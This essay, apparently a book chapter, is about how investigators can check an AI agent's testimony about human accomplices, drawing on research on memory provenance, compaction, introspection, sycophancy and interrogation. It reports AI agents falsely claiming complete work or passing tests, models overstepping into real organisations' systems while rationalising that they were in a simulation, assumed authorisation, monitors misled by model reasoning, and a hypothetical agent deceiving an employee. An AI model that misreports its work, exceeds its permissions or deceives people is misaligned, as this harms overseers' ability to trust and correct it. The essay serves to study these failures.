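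Those were textbook questions, so a strong model could fall back on what it had learned in training. It has learned nothing about who reset a particular password, so it would have no such knowledge to check a planted note against. In a separate test of two agent systems, Dash, Ge and colleagues (*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, 2026) found that planted entries succeeded about half the time. They warn that current systems have no robust way to track where an entry came from.

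### Compaction summaries

A compaction summary is usually a weaker source than a dated note, because it mixes a record of what happened with the model's view of what should happen next. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, took apart 667 summaries that OpenClaw's compaction step had produced during simulated tasks. They used an automated judge to check whether each of nearly 27,000 entries had a source, either in the output of the agent's tools or in the previous summary. The share without one depended heavily on the kind of entry:

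| Kind of entry | No source found |
|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 21.0% |
| Open tasks | 67.7% |
| Pending requests from the user | 86.1% |

The judge was strict, so the true shares are probably lower. It also did not accept the user's original instructions as a source, so an entry repeating a real request could count as unsupported. The 86% therefore does not measure how often the model invented entries. The pattern still helps trace names. An e-mail address in the list of identifiers was probably copied from somewhere, while a model may have inferred an entry such as "Anna has agreed to approve the request".

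The agent cannot tell the two sorts apart afterwards. In one task, a user wanted to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into an instruction to send the list, and the agent sent every title it had, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. In 29 of the 35 failed runs that Min and Chen analysed, the agent failed because it acted on a particular entry in a summary. Only four of those entries had support.

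When a model copies an unsupported entry from one summary into the next, the earlier summary becomes the entry's source, which can mislead investigators. They should keep every summary in the series, along with the text each one replaced, and trace a name back to the first summary that contains it. Then they should look for the name in the text the model used to write that summary.

Sometimes the source of a name cannot be recovered. *KVMem* (2026) states formally that two different histories can produce the same summary, and nobody can tell from the summary alone which one occurred. If Anna Keller approved a request in one history and Anna Kellner did in the other, "Anna approved the request" fits both. Summaries can also drop details. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports on agents that had three rules to follow and no copy of them outside the context. On average,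 about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. A helper's name that appeared once in a chat could easily be lost in the same way, and the model may make one up when asked.

### Weights and the questioner's own words

If a name appears in no log, context, note or summary, it came from the weights or from the person asking. Such a name is almost no evidence of who helped with the operation. The weights predate the operation, so the copy would be equally likely to give the name whether or not that person helped.

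Investigators can check whether the model's weights alone could have produced a name by putting the same questions to a second copy that has no context and no memory store. If that copy also names the head of network operations, the weights are enough to explain the name. If it does not, investigators have learned less, because a model can give different answers to the same question.

There are two exceptions. If somebody trained the model further on records of the operation, the weights may contain something about it, so the investigators need those training records. The agent may also have chosen whom to approach from among the people it knew about from training. In that case, a name from the weights would be slightly more likely than a random one to belong to a helper. But the same would be true of every other well-known person at the company, so the name is at most a reason to look at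 someone's records.

A name from the questioner is worse, because it can be mistaken for confirmation when the agent repeats it. Suppose an investigator asks whether "Daniel's team" had access to the password system, and two answers later the agent names Daniel Marsh. The agent has repeated the investigator's own suspicion and added a surname. A staff directory supplied for convenience can suggest 2,000 names in the same way. To detect this, investigators need the exact text of every question, instruction and file that anyone gave the copy, including in abandoned sessions. They can then see whether a human or the model used each name first.

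### Aliases, accounts and people

A trace through the agent's files usually ends at an account, or at a name that somebody typed. Identity resolution means working out which person is behind that account or name. For example, a message signed "Anna" may come from an account registered to Anna Kellner. The agent's log can connect the signature to the account, and the company's register can connect the account to Kellner. Showing that she was using the account when the message was sent takes evidence from outside the agent.

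Similar names make this harder, even when software has stored the right facts. In *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, Deng and Sinchaisri (2026) put ten public test conversations into one memory store and examined what it retrieved for questions about speakers who shared a first name with someone else. In 54% of cases, the retrieved text included a fact from a conversation with another speaker of the same name. Limiting the search to the conversation's participants reduced this to 30%. Their method for choosing between people could not distinguish two people whom the store recorded only as "john".

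In 94 of the 145 contaminated results on artificial data with better labels, the correct fact came first and the other person's fact came further down, so anyone who checked only the top note would have missed the problem. The researchers also made 60 requests for details that the store did not contain. Every search method returned the same kind of detail about somebody else unless the researchers added a check for missing answers. A copy looking for Anna Keller's badge number could therefore receive Anna Kellner's and report it in good faith.

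When Deng and Sinchaisri used a stricter filter that returned only facts about the person in the conversation, the mix-ups disappeared, but the system found only 2% of the facts about third parties. This is a problem here because accomplices often talk about third parties. *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026), which deals with memory for group conversations, distinguishes the person who provides information from the person it concerns. If Anna Kellner writes "Victor will take the disk out", she is the source and Victor is the subject. A note that reads "Victor will take the disk out" leaves out the source, so her claim about him reads as a plain fact.

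The safest practice is to list every alias, account and person separately, and to join two entries only when a record connects them. Listing one person twice creates extra work, but merging two people attributes each one's acts to the other, and that mistake is hard to see afterwards.

### Four of the twelve names

The investigators at the hypothetical company have the agent's logs, its memory store and a series of compaction summaries. Their provenance table for four of the people on the list might look like this.

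| Person and alleged act | Earliest trace of the name | Earliest trace of the act | First place they appear together | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Keller: approved an access request on 6 March | Staff directory that the agent opened on 2 March | Log, 6 March: approval from Anna Kellner's account, signed "Anna" | Compaction summary, 9 March | Probably a misattribution; no original record connects Keller to the approval |
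| Anna Kellner: answered a question about door badges | Same staff directory | Log, 3 March: reply from her account to a message signed with a manager's name | Log, 3 March | Contact through her account; the approval of 6 March moves to this row; nothing yet shows what she knew |
| Victor Osei: took a disk out of the building on 11 March | Display name on the night-shift account | Log, 11 March: "disk is out", sent from that account | Memory note, 11 March | Traced to an account that three people share, and no further |
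| Daniel Marsh: reset a password on 4 March | Investigator's third question | Log, 4 March: reset with no name attached | The agent's answer to the fifth question | No value as testimony; a copy without any records also names him |

The error about Anna Keller happened in two steps. On 6 March the agent saved a note that read "Anna approved access", which was accurate but gave no surname. Three days later, compaction produced a summary that added the surname of a different Anna in the staff directory. An investigator who read only the summary would have had a date, an act and the name of a real employee who wasn't involved in the approval. Moving the approval to Anna Kellner's row corrects the record of which account sent it, but she may have believed that the request came from her manager, or somebody else may have been signed in as her.

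## How far a model's account of its own conduct can be trusted

The investigators still don't know whether Anna Kellner understood what she was helping with, so they ask the copy about her. Suppose it answers: "On 3 March I sent her a message about door badges. I chose her because she was new. She knew what she was doing." The copy sounds equally sure of all three, but it would need a different kind of access to know each one.

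Whether a model sent someone a message is a question about its own conduct. The model can look for the message in its context or memory store, and investigators can look for it in a log.

Why it chose her is harder to establish. A log contains at most the reasoning the model wrote down at the time. For anything more, the model would have to introspect. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) say that a model introspects when it correctly describes one of its internal states and that state helped cause the description. Their example of a description that fails this test comes from Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model. After writing a short poem about elephants, it explained how it had worked and said it had read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan think it was imitating the way human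 writers talk about their work. An agent that says it chose Kellner because she was new could likewise be imitating the way recruiters talk in spy stories.

Even with perfect access to its own states, the model could truthfully report only that it *believed* Kellner knew. It formed that belief by interpreting what she wrote and did, and it may have interpreted her wrongly.

### Comparing agents' reports with their logs

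Claims about what a model did are the easiest to test, and several research groups tested them in 2026. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models five reviewing jobs, such as checking a billing service for security problems or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. All the files for a job fitted into each model's context. The instructions asked the model to review the files and report how it had scoped the review, and did not encourage it to hide gaps. Each model did each job 20 times, except for three jobs that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs.

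The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In about four-fifths of those runs, the final report claimed a complete review or did not mention the unopened files. This share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, and it was not reliably lower for more capable models from the same company.

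The researchers had also planted defects in the files, so they could see what a reader of each report would have missed:

| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Left files unopened and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

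Agents that admitted gaps in their reviews missed the most defects, but their readers knew that someone had to look again. An agent that claimed a complete review gave no such warning and still missed more than half of the defects.

Smyth and colleagues tested only five deliberately demanding jobs and used a language model to classify the reports. The percentages therefore don't measure how often an agent would misdescribe its dealings with people. But the agents contradicted the record of their own actions even though it was in their context. A copy that still has the original messages in its context could do the same.

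Delegating work to subagents did not solve the problem. In a further experiment with six of the models, agents required to use subagents more often opened every file, but when a review was still incomplete, the report did not disclose this in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Smyth and colleagues also cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 can pass on a subagent's claims without checking them. So if a subagent wrote to Kellner, the main agent's statement about her may be second-hand, even if it is in the first person.

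Coding agents' reports on ordinary work leave out most of what happened. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined 5,851 sessions in which developers had used coding agents on their own projects, and compared each agent's closing message with its log. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the session's actions. Some omission is unavoidable, since a complete report would be as long as the log, but a single exchange with a helper could easily be left out.

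Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared the reports with the agents' plans. When an agent had followed its plan, its report matched the log. The further it had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log. If the agent at the company planned to have Victor Osei carry out the disk but then found somebody else, its later account might still name Osei. This example is only a guess, because the researchers compared the order of broad types of action, such as reading and writing, and did not look at names. The possibility still gives investigators a reason to search the context for plans that the agent dropped.

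Some of the false claims in these sessions described the results of actions the agents had not taken. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had searched the test files but never run a test. Another said it had created a numbered request to change the code when it had only inspected existing work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich report an overall rate of 35.3% for unsupported claims, but they draw no conclusion from it because the model that judged the claims agreed poorly with a human coder and erred in the agents' favor.

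*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) finds a similar gap between a real action and the broader outcome the agent claims. An agent that had only sent Kellner a message could likewise report, "I recruited Kellner." An investigator who checked the log would find the message and might then accept the claim of recruitment as well.

Admissions of failure may be more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, found nine final reports that the records contradicted, and all nine claimed the work was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure was contradicted. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a model's statement "I never found out who reset the password" is more believable than "I persuaded Daniel to reset it".

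### What Anthropic accepted in July and withdrew in September

In 2026 Anthropic searched its transcripts and found that its own models had broken into outside systems during security tests, and it had to work out why. In each test, the model's task was to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's computers. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access, and they ended up inside the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had the full transcripts and the models themselves, so it was in a better position than most investigators will be.

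The first account, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), appeared on 30 July, a week after the review of transcripts began. One of the models, Mythos 5, had repeatedly written in its reasoning that everything around it was simulated. Anthropic took this at face value and wrote that the models had acted under a false belief about their surroundings. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a fault in what the model was disposed to do. But Anthropic also described how Mythos 5 had noticed signs of the real internet and reasoned its way back to the conclusion that it was in a simulation, and said that the model had gone further than it should have, whatever it believed.

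In September Anthropic withdrew this reading, saying it should not have made such strong claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed". After further tests, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had pursued their task recklessly. It found no sign that they had goals of their own or had tried to hide what they had done.

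The main new method was to question the model partway through a run that had already finished. The researchers cut the transcript off at a chosen point, added a question from a human, and had the model answer. The message reads as if someone had interrupted the model mid-task. The researchers could repeat this at many points and with different questions, starting from the same text each time. Nobody can do that with a human witness, who remembers having answered before. But the answers depended on the wording. A general question such as "What's going on?" often got a different response from a direct one about the internet, so investigators need rules for wording questions.

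### Tests of whether the answers were sincere

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, the researchers took each piece of output that the model had received from its software during the run and showed it to a separate copy without the rest of the transcript. They asked each copy whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the run, the model had clearly recognised a sign of the real internet only three times, in about 1% of its actions. It had treated the outputs of 72% of its actions as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

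So Mythos 5 was able to tell that the evidence pointed to real systems, but something in the run stopped it from doing so. That doesn't mean it knew the truth and pretended otherwise. The separate copies had not read the instruction that said there was no internet, and they were answering a direct question, whereas nobody had asked the model anything during the run. The gap between 79% and 1% reflects the combined effect of all these differences.

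The result still gives investigators reason to be careful about how much context a copy is given. A copy shown the whole operation may read Kellner's polite reply as a sign of cooperation, while a fresh copy shown only the reply might see an employee answering her manager.

The answers also changed during the run. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Soon after Mythos 5 had committed to the plan that did the damage, it acknowledged this possibility in up to about 88% of its answers. By action 250, out of nearly 1,900, the share had fallen to about 15%. Anthropic thinks the early answers suggest that the model knowingly risked doing harm. The later denials could be insincere, or the model could by then have convinced itself that it was in a simulation, and the percentages fit both explanations.

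Compaction changed the answers again. Acknowledgements fell almost to zero after the first compaction, jumped to about 40% after the second, and then settled at around 30%. The weights were the same throughout, and the harm was equally real after both summaries. Anthropic notes these shifts without explaining them. They show that a copy seized on Tuesday might admit something that a copy seized on Monday would deny, only because the summary had changed in between, but they don't show which answers were sincere.

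Acknowledgements of possible harm also rose, from 13% to 27%, when the researchers described a question as a private note that the operators would not read. Anthropic takes this as a hint that the model holds back such concerns when it is talking to people, though it doesn't consider the effect large. Another explanation is that a private note is the kind of text in which people confess, so a model may write more confessions in one, whether or not they are true. Here they were true because the systems were real, but an investigator who promised the copy privacy and got four extra names would have no such assurance that the names were correct.

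When the model had admitted some chance of real harm, the researchers then asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it retreated from the admission and asserted that the environment was certainly simulated and that there was no risk. It stopped or reduced what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange, it had estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When challenged, it called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to between 1% and 2%.

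Anthropic argues that when two answers contradict, at least one of them cannot be an honest report of what the model believes. This seems slightly too strong, because a question can make a speaker reconsider, and the model may have had no settled belief to report. But the researchers gave it no new evidence about the target. They only asked it to justify itself, and its estimate shifted in the direction that let it continue. A model that names Kellner and then becomes more certain about her under pressure may be doing something similar.

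Comparing what Mythos 5 said with what it did showed that its stated beliefs were a poor guide to its actions. The researchers edited the transcript to make it more obvious that the systems were real. At one point in the run, this raised the share of responses in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It gave up that route completely only when the researchers edited the output to state outright that the machine was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of trials. Tools that read a model's internal activity gave weak hints of unspoken doubt, which Anthropic regards as inconclusive on their own.

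Another model in the investigation, which Anthropic uses internally for research, was much more willing to admit fault. The researchers told it that it had accepted evidence for a simulation and explained away evidence against one, and asked whether this was biased. It conceded at least part of the charge every time, and all of it in 60% of its answers. The charge was fair, and these admissions look more honest than Mythos 5's denials, but the question spelled out the answer, and a model inclined to agree with people might have conceded an unfair charge just as readily. In 75% of its answers to another question, the same model said it would not proceed against a real target. In most of those answers it then continued anyway, usually after arguing that this target was simulated.

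An account like this can also mislead whoever reads it. Anthropic tested an automated monitor, itself a language model, on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about 50% when the researchers removed that reasoning. The reasoning's talk of a simulation had led the monitor to treat the actions as permitted. Human investigators may be misled just as easily, so they should study what the agent did before they read its explanation.

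Anthropic was investigating its own models and used other language models to classify most of the answers. It warns that the absolute rates are less reliable than comparisons between conditions, and it has commissioned an independent investigation from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

### Whether models can introspect at all

People are not a good standard for judging a model's account of its own conduct. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often confabulate explanations of their own behaviour. Comșa and Shanahan describe a view that people understand their own minds much as they understand other people's, by observing behaviour and interpreting it. They think a language model can do this too. They asked an older Gemini model whether its sampling temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, was high or low. The model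 answered correctly at a low setting, because its recent answers had been plain and consistent, but incorrectly at a high one.

Comșa and Shanahan count the correct answer as a minimal case of introspection, though anybody who read the same outputs could have reached the same conclusion. If the copy works out why it chose Kellner by rereading its messages, its explanation adds little to what an investigator could learn from the log.

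A model's account of its reasons would be stronger evidence if the model could consult the internal states that produced its behaviour. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model could detect a change to its internal activity. He recorded the activity that goes with a word such as "dust", subtracted the average activity for other words, and added the difference to the model's activity while it answered. The prompt explained that somebody might inject a "thought" and asked whether the model detected one. To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then identify the word.

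Claude Opus 4.1, now an old model, performed best along with Opus 4, succeeding in about 20% of trials at the most favourable settings. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one, so its reports had some connection with what was going on inside it. Lindsey nevertheless calls the ability "highly unreliable" and warns that the model may have invented much of what it added about its experience, such as how intense the thought felt.

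Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on intent. He asked the model for the first word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but forced its answer to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually said the word was an accident. When he repeated the trial but injected the concept of bread into the model's activity before the forced answer, the model often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for having said it. Injecting the concept after the forced answer had no such effect, which suggests that the model's reply about its intent drew on its earlier activity.

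This answer is evidence of both real access and confabulation. The model drew on an internal trace to decide whether it had meant the word, but it invented the explanation. A copy might similarly have some basis for saying "I meant to contact her" but none for the reason it then gives.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that simpler processes could explain such results. In one set of earlier experiments, researchers asked models to predict labels computed from the models' own internal activity. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the input words, and these did as well as the models or better. In a related test, they removed the connection between the labels and the meaning of the text, and the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the most common answer. The models could therefore have succeeded by reading the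 questions, without examining their own internal activity.

This objection doesn't apply to Lindsey's injections, which change the activity directly. The other explanation Singh and colleagues propose is that a model detects something unusual without representing that the change happened inside it. They added trials in which they injected nothing but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, two open models that had reproduced Lindsey's pattern in the original test, frequently reported these new trials as injected thoughts. When asked to choose between a manipulated prompt, an injected thought and no manipulation, neither model could reliably tell the two manipulations apart.

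It isn't clear that this refutes Lindsey's result. In his successful trials the model had to name the injected concept, which takes more than a general sense that something is odd. However, injecting a concept also makes a model more likely to say the word. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models because outsiders have no access to their internal activity. They also accept that a system could monitor its own states without knowing where a disturbance came from, and they conclude only that the current evidence is insufficient. Both sides agree that nobody should rely on a model's description of its inner workings without other evidence, which is the point that matters most to an investigator.

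Researchers have also started to look for signs inside a model that would distinguish a faithful report from an invented one. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a model to make choices for fictional characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would prefer. Each character had randomly generated hidden preferences about things like noise and price. The model learned only from the choices, never from a description of the preferences. The researchers then asked it how much weight it had given to each feature.

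Early in training, the model's choices already followed the hidden preferences closely, with a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. But its descriptions of how it chose had a correlation of only 0.25 with its actual choices. Later in training, the correlations were 0.92 for the choices and 0.83 for the descriptions. So a model can behave almost the same way at two stages and describe its behaviour accurately at only one of them. Since the preferences were random, the accurate descriptions could not have come from common sense about washing machines.

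Atkinson and colleagues then built 32 pairs of models, each with one faithful and one unfaithful reporter, and measured how much the internal components a model used to make a choice overlapped with those it used to describe that choice. On a scale where 1 means identical use, the average similarity was 0.34 for faithful models and 0.08 for unfaithful ones. The method might one day help assess reports that nobody can check in any other way. But the two groups' scores overlap, so it can distinguish groups of models without showing whether a particular model is faithful, and an investigator has only one agent to question. The preferences tested were also lasting and trained into the weights, unlike an agent's reason for writing to a particular employee on a single occasion.

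The overlap also raises the possibility of what Atkinson and colleagues call a "correct confabulator", a model that describes itself accurately by a process unrelated to the state it describes. The copy might correctly say that it chose Kellner because she was new, but give that reason only because it is an obvious one for choosing someone. Its statement would then be no better as evidence than an investigator's own guess.

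### What another person knew or intended

Better introspection would not show what Kellner knew, because her knowledge was never one of the model's internal states. A model can be confident of another party's consent without any evidence of it, as Claude Opus 4.7 was in Anthropic's investigation. The model was looking for a fictional company and came across a real one with a nearly identical name. When the researchers interrupted the transcript and asked whether the company was real, the model answered yes 89% of the time. When they asked whether it was authorised to access the company's system, it answered yes 75% of the time and was unsure in the rest of its answers. It usually explained that the company had probably made an arrangement with the organisers of the exercise.

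No such arrangement existed. The model had inferred one from the similar name and from being able to reach the company's system from the exercise. When the researchers reran key moments, the model questioned the system's ownership or its own permission in only 1.5% of runs. When they then asked who exactly had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not have permission. The pointed question may have invited that concession, but in this case the concession was correct. The question had made the model look for a specific grant of permission, which did not exist.

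"She knew what she was doing" might be the same kind of statement. The model may have inferred Kellner's agreement from her reply and the door opening afterwards. The mistake about the company also suited the model's task, since it could go on attacking a target that had consented. Believing that Kellner was a willing partner could be just as convenient for an agent that was deceiving her. Anthropic did not test claims about accomplices, so this is an inference from similar behaviour, but it is a good reason not to treat the copy as a neutral observer of her state of mind.

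Investigators can test the claim about what Kellner knew by breaking it down into events. The agent may have told her plainly that it was an AI acting without the company's permission. She may have asked what the badges were for and got a true answer, or suggested deleting the messages afterwards. Each of these events would have left words that investigators can look for and that anyone can interpret as well as the model can. If the copy cannot point to any such event, its statement about what she knew is an opinion without a stated basis.

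In Kellner's case, the log is already evidence against the copy, because the message she answered on 3 March carried a manager's name. Unless a later message revealed who was really writing, the most natural reading is that she thought she was helping her manager.

If the log had not survived, investigators could still have checked "I sent her this message" against Kellner's inbox or the mail server. The message might even have cleared her, if it turned out to be signed by her manager. They could not have checked "She knew what she was doing" until the copy identified what she wrote or did that it based this on.

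## Questioning the model without suggesting the answer

Investigators have to ask the copy more questions to find out why it says that Kellner knew what she was doing. Each question becomes part of the copy's context, and the copy can then repeat a name from a question as testimony, as the question about Daniel's team showed.

Police who question human suspects have long faced the same problem. In 2026 a criminologist tried their methods on a chatbot.

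### How ChatGPT came to accept a hack it had not done

Paul Heaton is the academic director of a centre for fairness in criminal justice at the University of Pennsylvania's law school. According to The Intercept, he spent a weekend trying to make ChatGPT confess to hacking his email and texting his contacts. ChatGPT could not have done this, so any confession would be false. Heaton used the Reid technique, a confrontational method that many American police departments have adopted since the 1950s. The interrogator assumes the suspect is guilty, ignores denials and steadily increases the psychological pressure.

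ChatGPT denied the hack. Heaton told it that things would go better if it admitted what it had done, and he threatened it, but it kept denying the hack. Knox (2026), in *A Chatbot's False Confession*, quotes one of its replies: "I won't produce a false confession".

Heaton then lied about the evidence, which American police may legally do. He looked up the name of a real employee at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and told the chatbot that this person had found a flaw in its code that allowed the hack. By Heaton's account, ChatGPT still treated the accusation as impossible but admitted that it couldn't disprove his claims. He offered to draft a confession for it and revised the wording until it agreed.

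According to the final statement, "OpenAI's investigation concluded" that an architectural flaw had caused a system associated with the session to send the messages. ChatGPT accepted this conclusion and offered to help the technical team prevent a repeat.

In the statement, the chatbot accepts someone else's conclusion rather than recalling hacking anything. Accepting it would have been sensible if OpenAI really had investigated and found this. People who hear only that a chatbot confessed will miss the difference. An investigator could obscure it just as easily by writing "the AI confirmed that Daniel reset the password" when the copy had only deferred to what the investigator told it.

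This was one informal demonstration, known mainly from Heaton's own description, and the journalist who reported it is a fellow at his centre. Heaton tried his tactics one after another on the same chatbot, so the false evidence may have worked by itself or needed the earlier pressure, or the negotiated wording may have mattered most.

*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) suggests a possible reason for ChatGPT's behaviour: models trained to satisfy users may accept a claim because they can't refute it. The investigators' copy would often be unable to refute what it is told. If somebody tells it about a message that is missing from its records, it can't rule out that compaction removed the message.

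### Fabricated evidence and repeated doubt

Controlled experiments support the idea that false evidence can change a model's answer. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a model write false claims based on real news articles. They then asked seven models how strongly they believed each claim, from 1 to 5. GPT-5 gave the subtlest claims an average of 1.94. The researchers next had a model fabricate supporting evidence, check it for anything another model might recognise as false, and rewrite it. After three rounds, GPT-5's average rose to 3.91. Across all seven models, belief in the false claims rose by an average of 93%.

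GPT-5 is no longer current, and believing convincing evidence is not in itself a fault. Human experts also judged 89.5% of the fabricated evidence credible. But if an investigator falsely claims to have recovered the messages and the copy agrees, he has learned only that the claim was plausible.

Expressing doubt can change a model's answers too. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six older models whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine. Asking "Are you sure?" and inviting the model to reconsider changed 4% to 11% of the answers, depending on the model. Telling the model that it was wrong changed about 15% to 34%. Overall, telling the models they were wrong turned 19.4% of all answers from right to wrong and 6.1% from wrong to right. About 60% of the initial answers were right, so there were more right answers to change,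 but even allowing for that, the models were still about twice as likely to change a right answer as a wrong one.

Newer models also give in if the pressure lasts long enough. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had one model play a user who sincerely believed something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. This simulated user argued with another model for up to 25 turns, answering its latest reply each time. The table shows how often four commercial models eventually stated the false belief as true, across 100 questions each.

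| Model | Gave in by turn 5 | Gave in by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |

These figures include between 2% and 8% of questions on which the model did not give the correct answer at the start. On the rest, it gave the correct answer first and then abandoned it. Where Tang and colleagues could read the model's reasoning at the moment it gave in, the reasoning still contained the correct answer in 83% of cases for Gemini and DeepSeek and in half of them for Claude Sonnet 5. Investigators should therefore save the copy's reasoning along with its answers. The copy might name Daniel Marsh in its answer after acknowledging in its reasoning that no record identifies him.

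The model's position weakened most often when the simulated user appealed to emotion. It weakened in 80% of turns when the user complained of feeling stupid or dismissed and in 72% when the user got angry, compared with about 25% after plain disagreement. The simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have turned to emotion when the model's position was already weakening. Still, an investigator who tells the copy how badly his colleagues have suffered may pressure it without meaning to.

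Different models respond to different kinds of pressure. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed conversations about moral questions with and without a single line of pushback to isolate that line's effect. GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but only 5 points more often when the user expressed mild doubt. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increase was 13 points with the opposite opinion and 22 with mild doubt. Claude Opus 5 showed no increase in either case. A copy that resists one kind of pushback may therefore give in to another.

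Both kinds of pushback had an effect nearly 40 points larger on questions where a model's answers already varied when it was asked repeatedly. If the copy's records link the password reset to a team but not to a person, its answers are likely to vary too, and it would probably be easy to push it towards naming any member of the team.

A model that changes its answer under pressure may be correcting a mistake or just giving in. Huang and Zhang found that, on arithmetic questions, one model redid its working when pressed and corrected itself, while another dropped correct answers without showing any new work. An investigator can draw the same distinction by checking whether the copy has pointed to a record it had overlooked or has only changed the name.

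An investigator can learn very little from a model's apology. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) found that when users disagreed with models, the models kept their original claim in 58.7% of the replies that contained an apology. Apologies also became more common as the challenges became stronger. A copy that says "I'm sorry, you're right to press me on this" has therefore not admitted to hiding somebody.

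### Quotas and agreed wording

Asking for a set number of names can produce false ones even if the investigator never mentions anybody. Suppose the copy's records identify two people, but the investigator estimates that there were four helpers and asks for all four. The copy then has to contradict the question or supply two more names. Asking for a name for every act has the same effect, because some acts may have had no human helper. None of the experiments above tested quotas, but a model that tends to fill gaps will probably also fill gaps that an investigator's question creates.

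Drafting a statement for the copy to approve creates a different problem, because the investigator can weaken the wording until the copy accepts it. Suppose the copy rejects "Daniel knowingly helped" but accepts "Daniel's action was consistent with helping". The second sentence is also true of an employee doing his job, but a reader who sees it next to Daniel's name in a signed statement may well take it as an accusation.

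### What research on human interviews has found

Psychologists can test interview methods on people by arranging for some subjects to be guilty and others innocent. *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* (Catlin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) combined 29 such experiments, most of them with American college students. It compared accusatorial questioning (the Reid technique is the best-known example) with information-gathering interviews and with simply asking people whether they did it.

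The odds of a false confession were 4.41 times as high under accusatorial questioning as in information-gathering interviews. If 10 in 100 innocent people confessed in an information-gathering interview, about 33 in 100 would confess under accusatorial questioning. The true ratio could plausibly lie anywhere between about 1.8 and 11. True confessions were also less common under accusatorial questioning, although that difference could be due to chance.

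Catlin and colleagues also found that fabricated evidence raised the odds of a false confession about 4.5 times compared with information-gathering. Minimisation, which means playing down the seriousness of the act or hinting at leniency, raised them about four times. They advise caution about these results for individual tactics because the studies behind them were less consistent.

In a 2005 experiment, researchers accused guilty and innocent participants of cheating. *Investigating True and False Confessions Within a Novel Experimental Paradigm* reports that minimisation and an open offer of a deal each increased both true and false confessions, and made a confession a less reliable sign of guilt. If an offer had the same effect on a copy, the investigators could learn the names of more real helpers but have less reason to believe any one name.

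Buckley (2024), writing for the firm that teaches the Reid technique, denies in *Research Scientist Gets It Wrong* that the technique has a high rate of false confessions. He blames false confessions on interrogators who make threats, promise leniency or go on for too long. So even the method's defenders regard threats and promises of leniency as dangerous.

The best-known alternative is PEACE, which police use in the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand and Norway. The letters stand for planning and preparation, engage and explain, account, closure, and evaluation. The interviewer explains the ground rules, builds rapport and asks for a full account before probing its details. The aim is to collect checkable information, whether or not it amounts to a confession.

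### Which of these findings apply to a model

Many false confessions depend on physical exhaustion and fear. The Intercept reports that in more than half of the exonerations involving a false confession, the questioning had lasted over 12 hours. Knox, whose roommate was murdered in Italy in 2007, says police questioned her for 53 hours over five days, kept her awake and denied her food. She signed a statement accusing Patrick Lumumba, a bar owner who had nothing to do with the murder.

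A model can't be deprived of sleep, and there is no good evidence that it wants an interview to end. Commenting on Heaton's result, Saul Kassin, a psychologist and expert on false confessions, noted that ChatGPT confessed falsely even though it lacks many of the weaknesses that lead people to do so.

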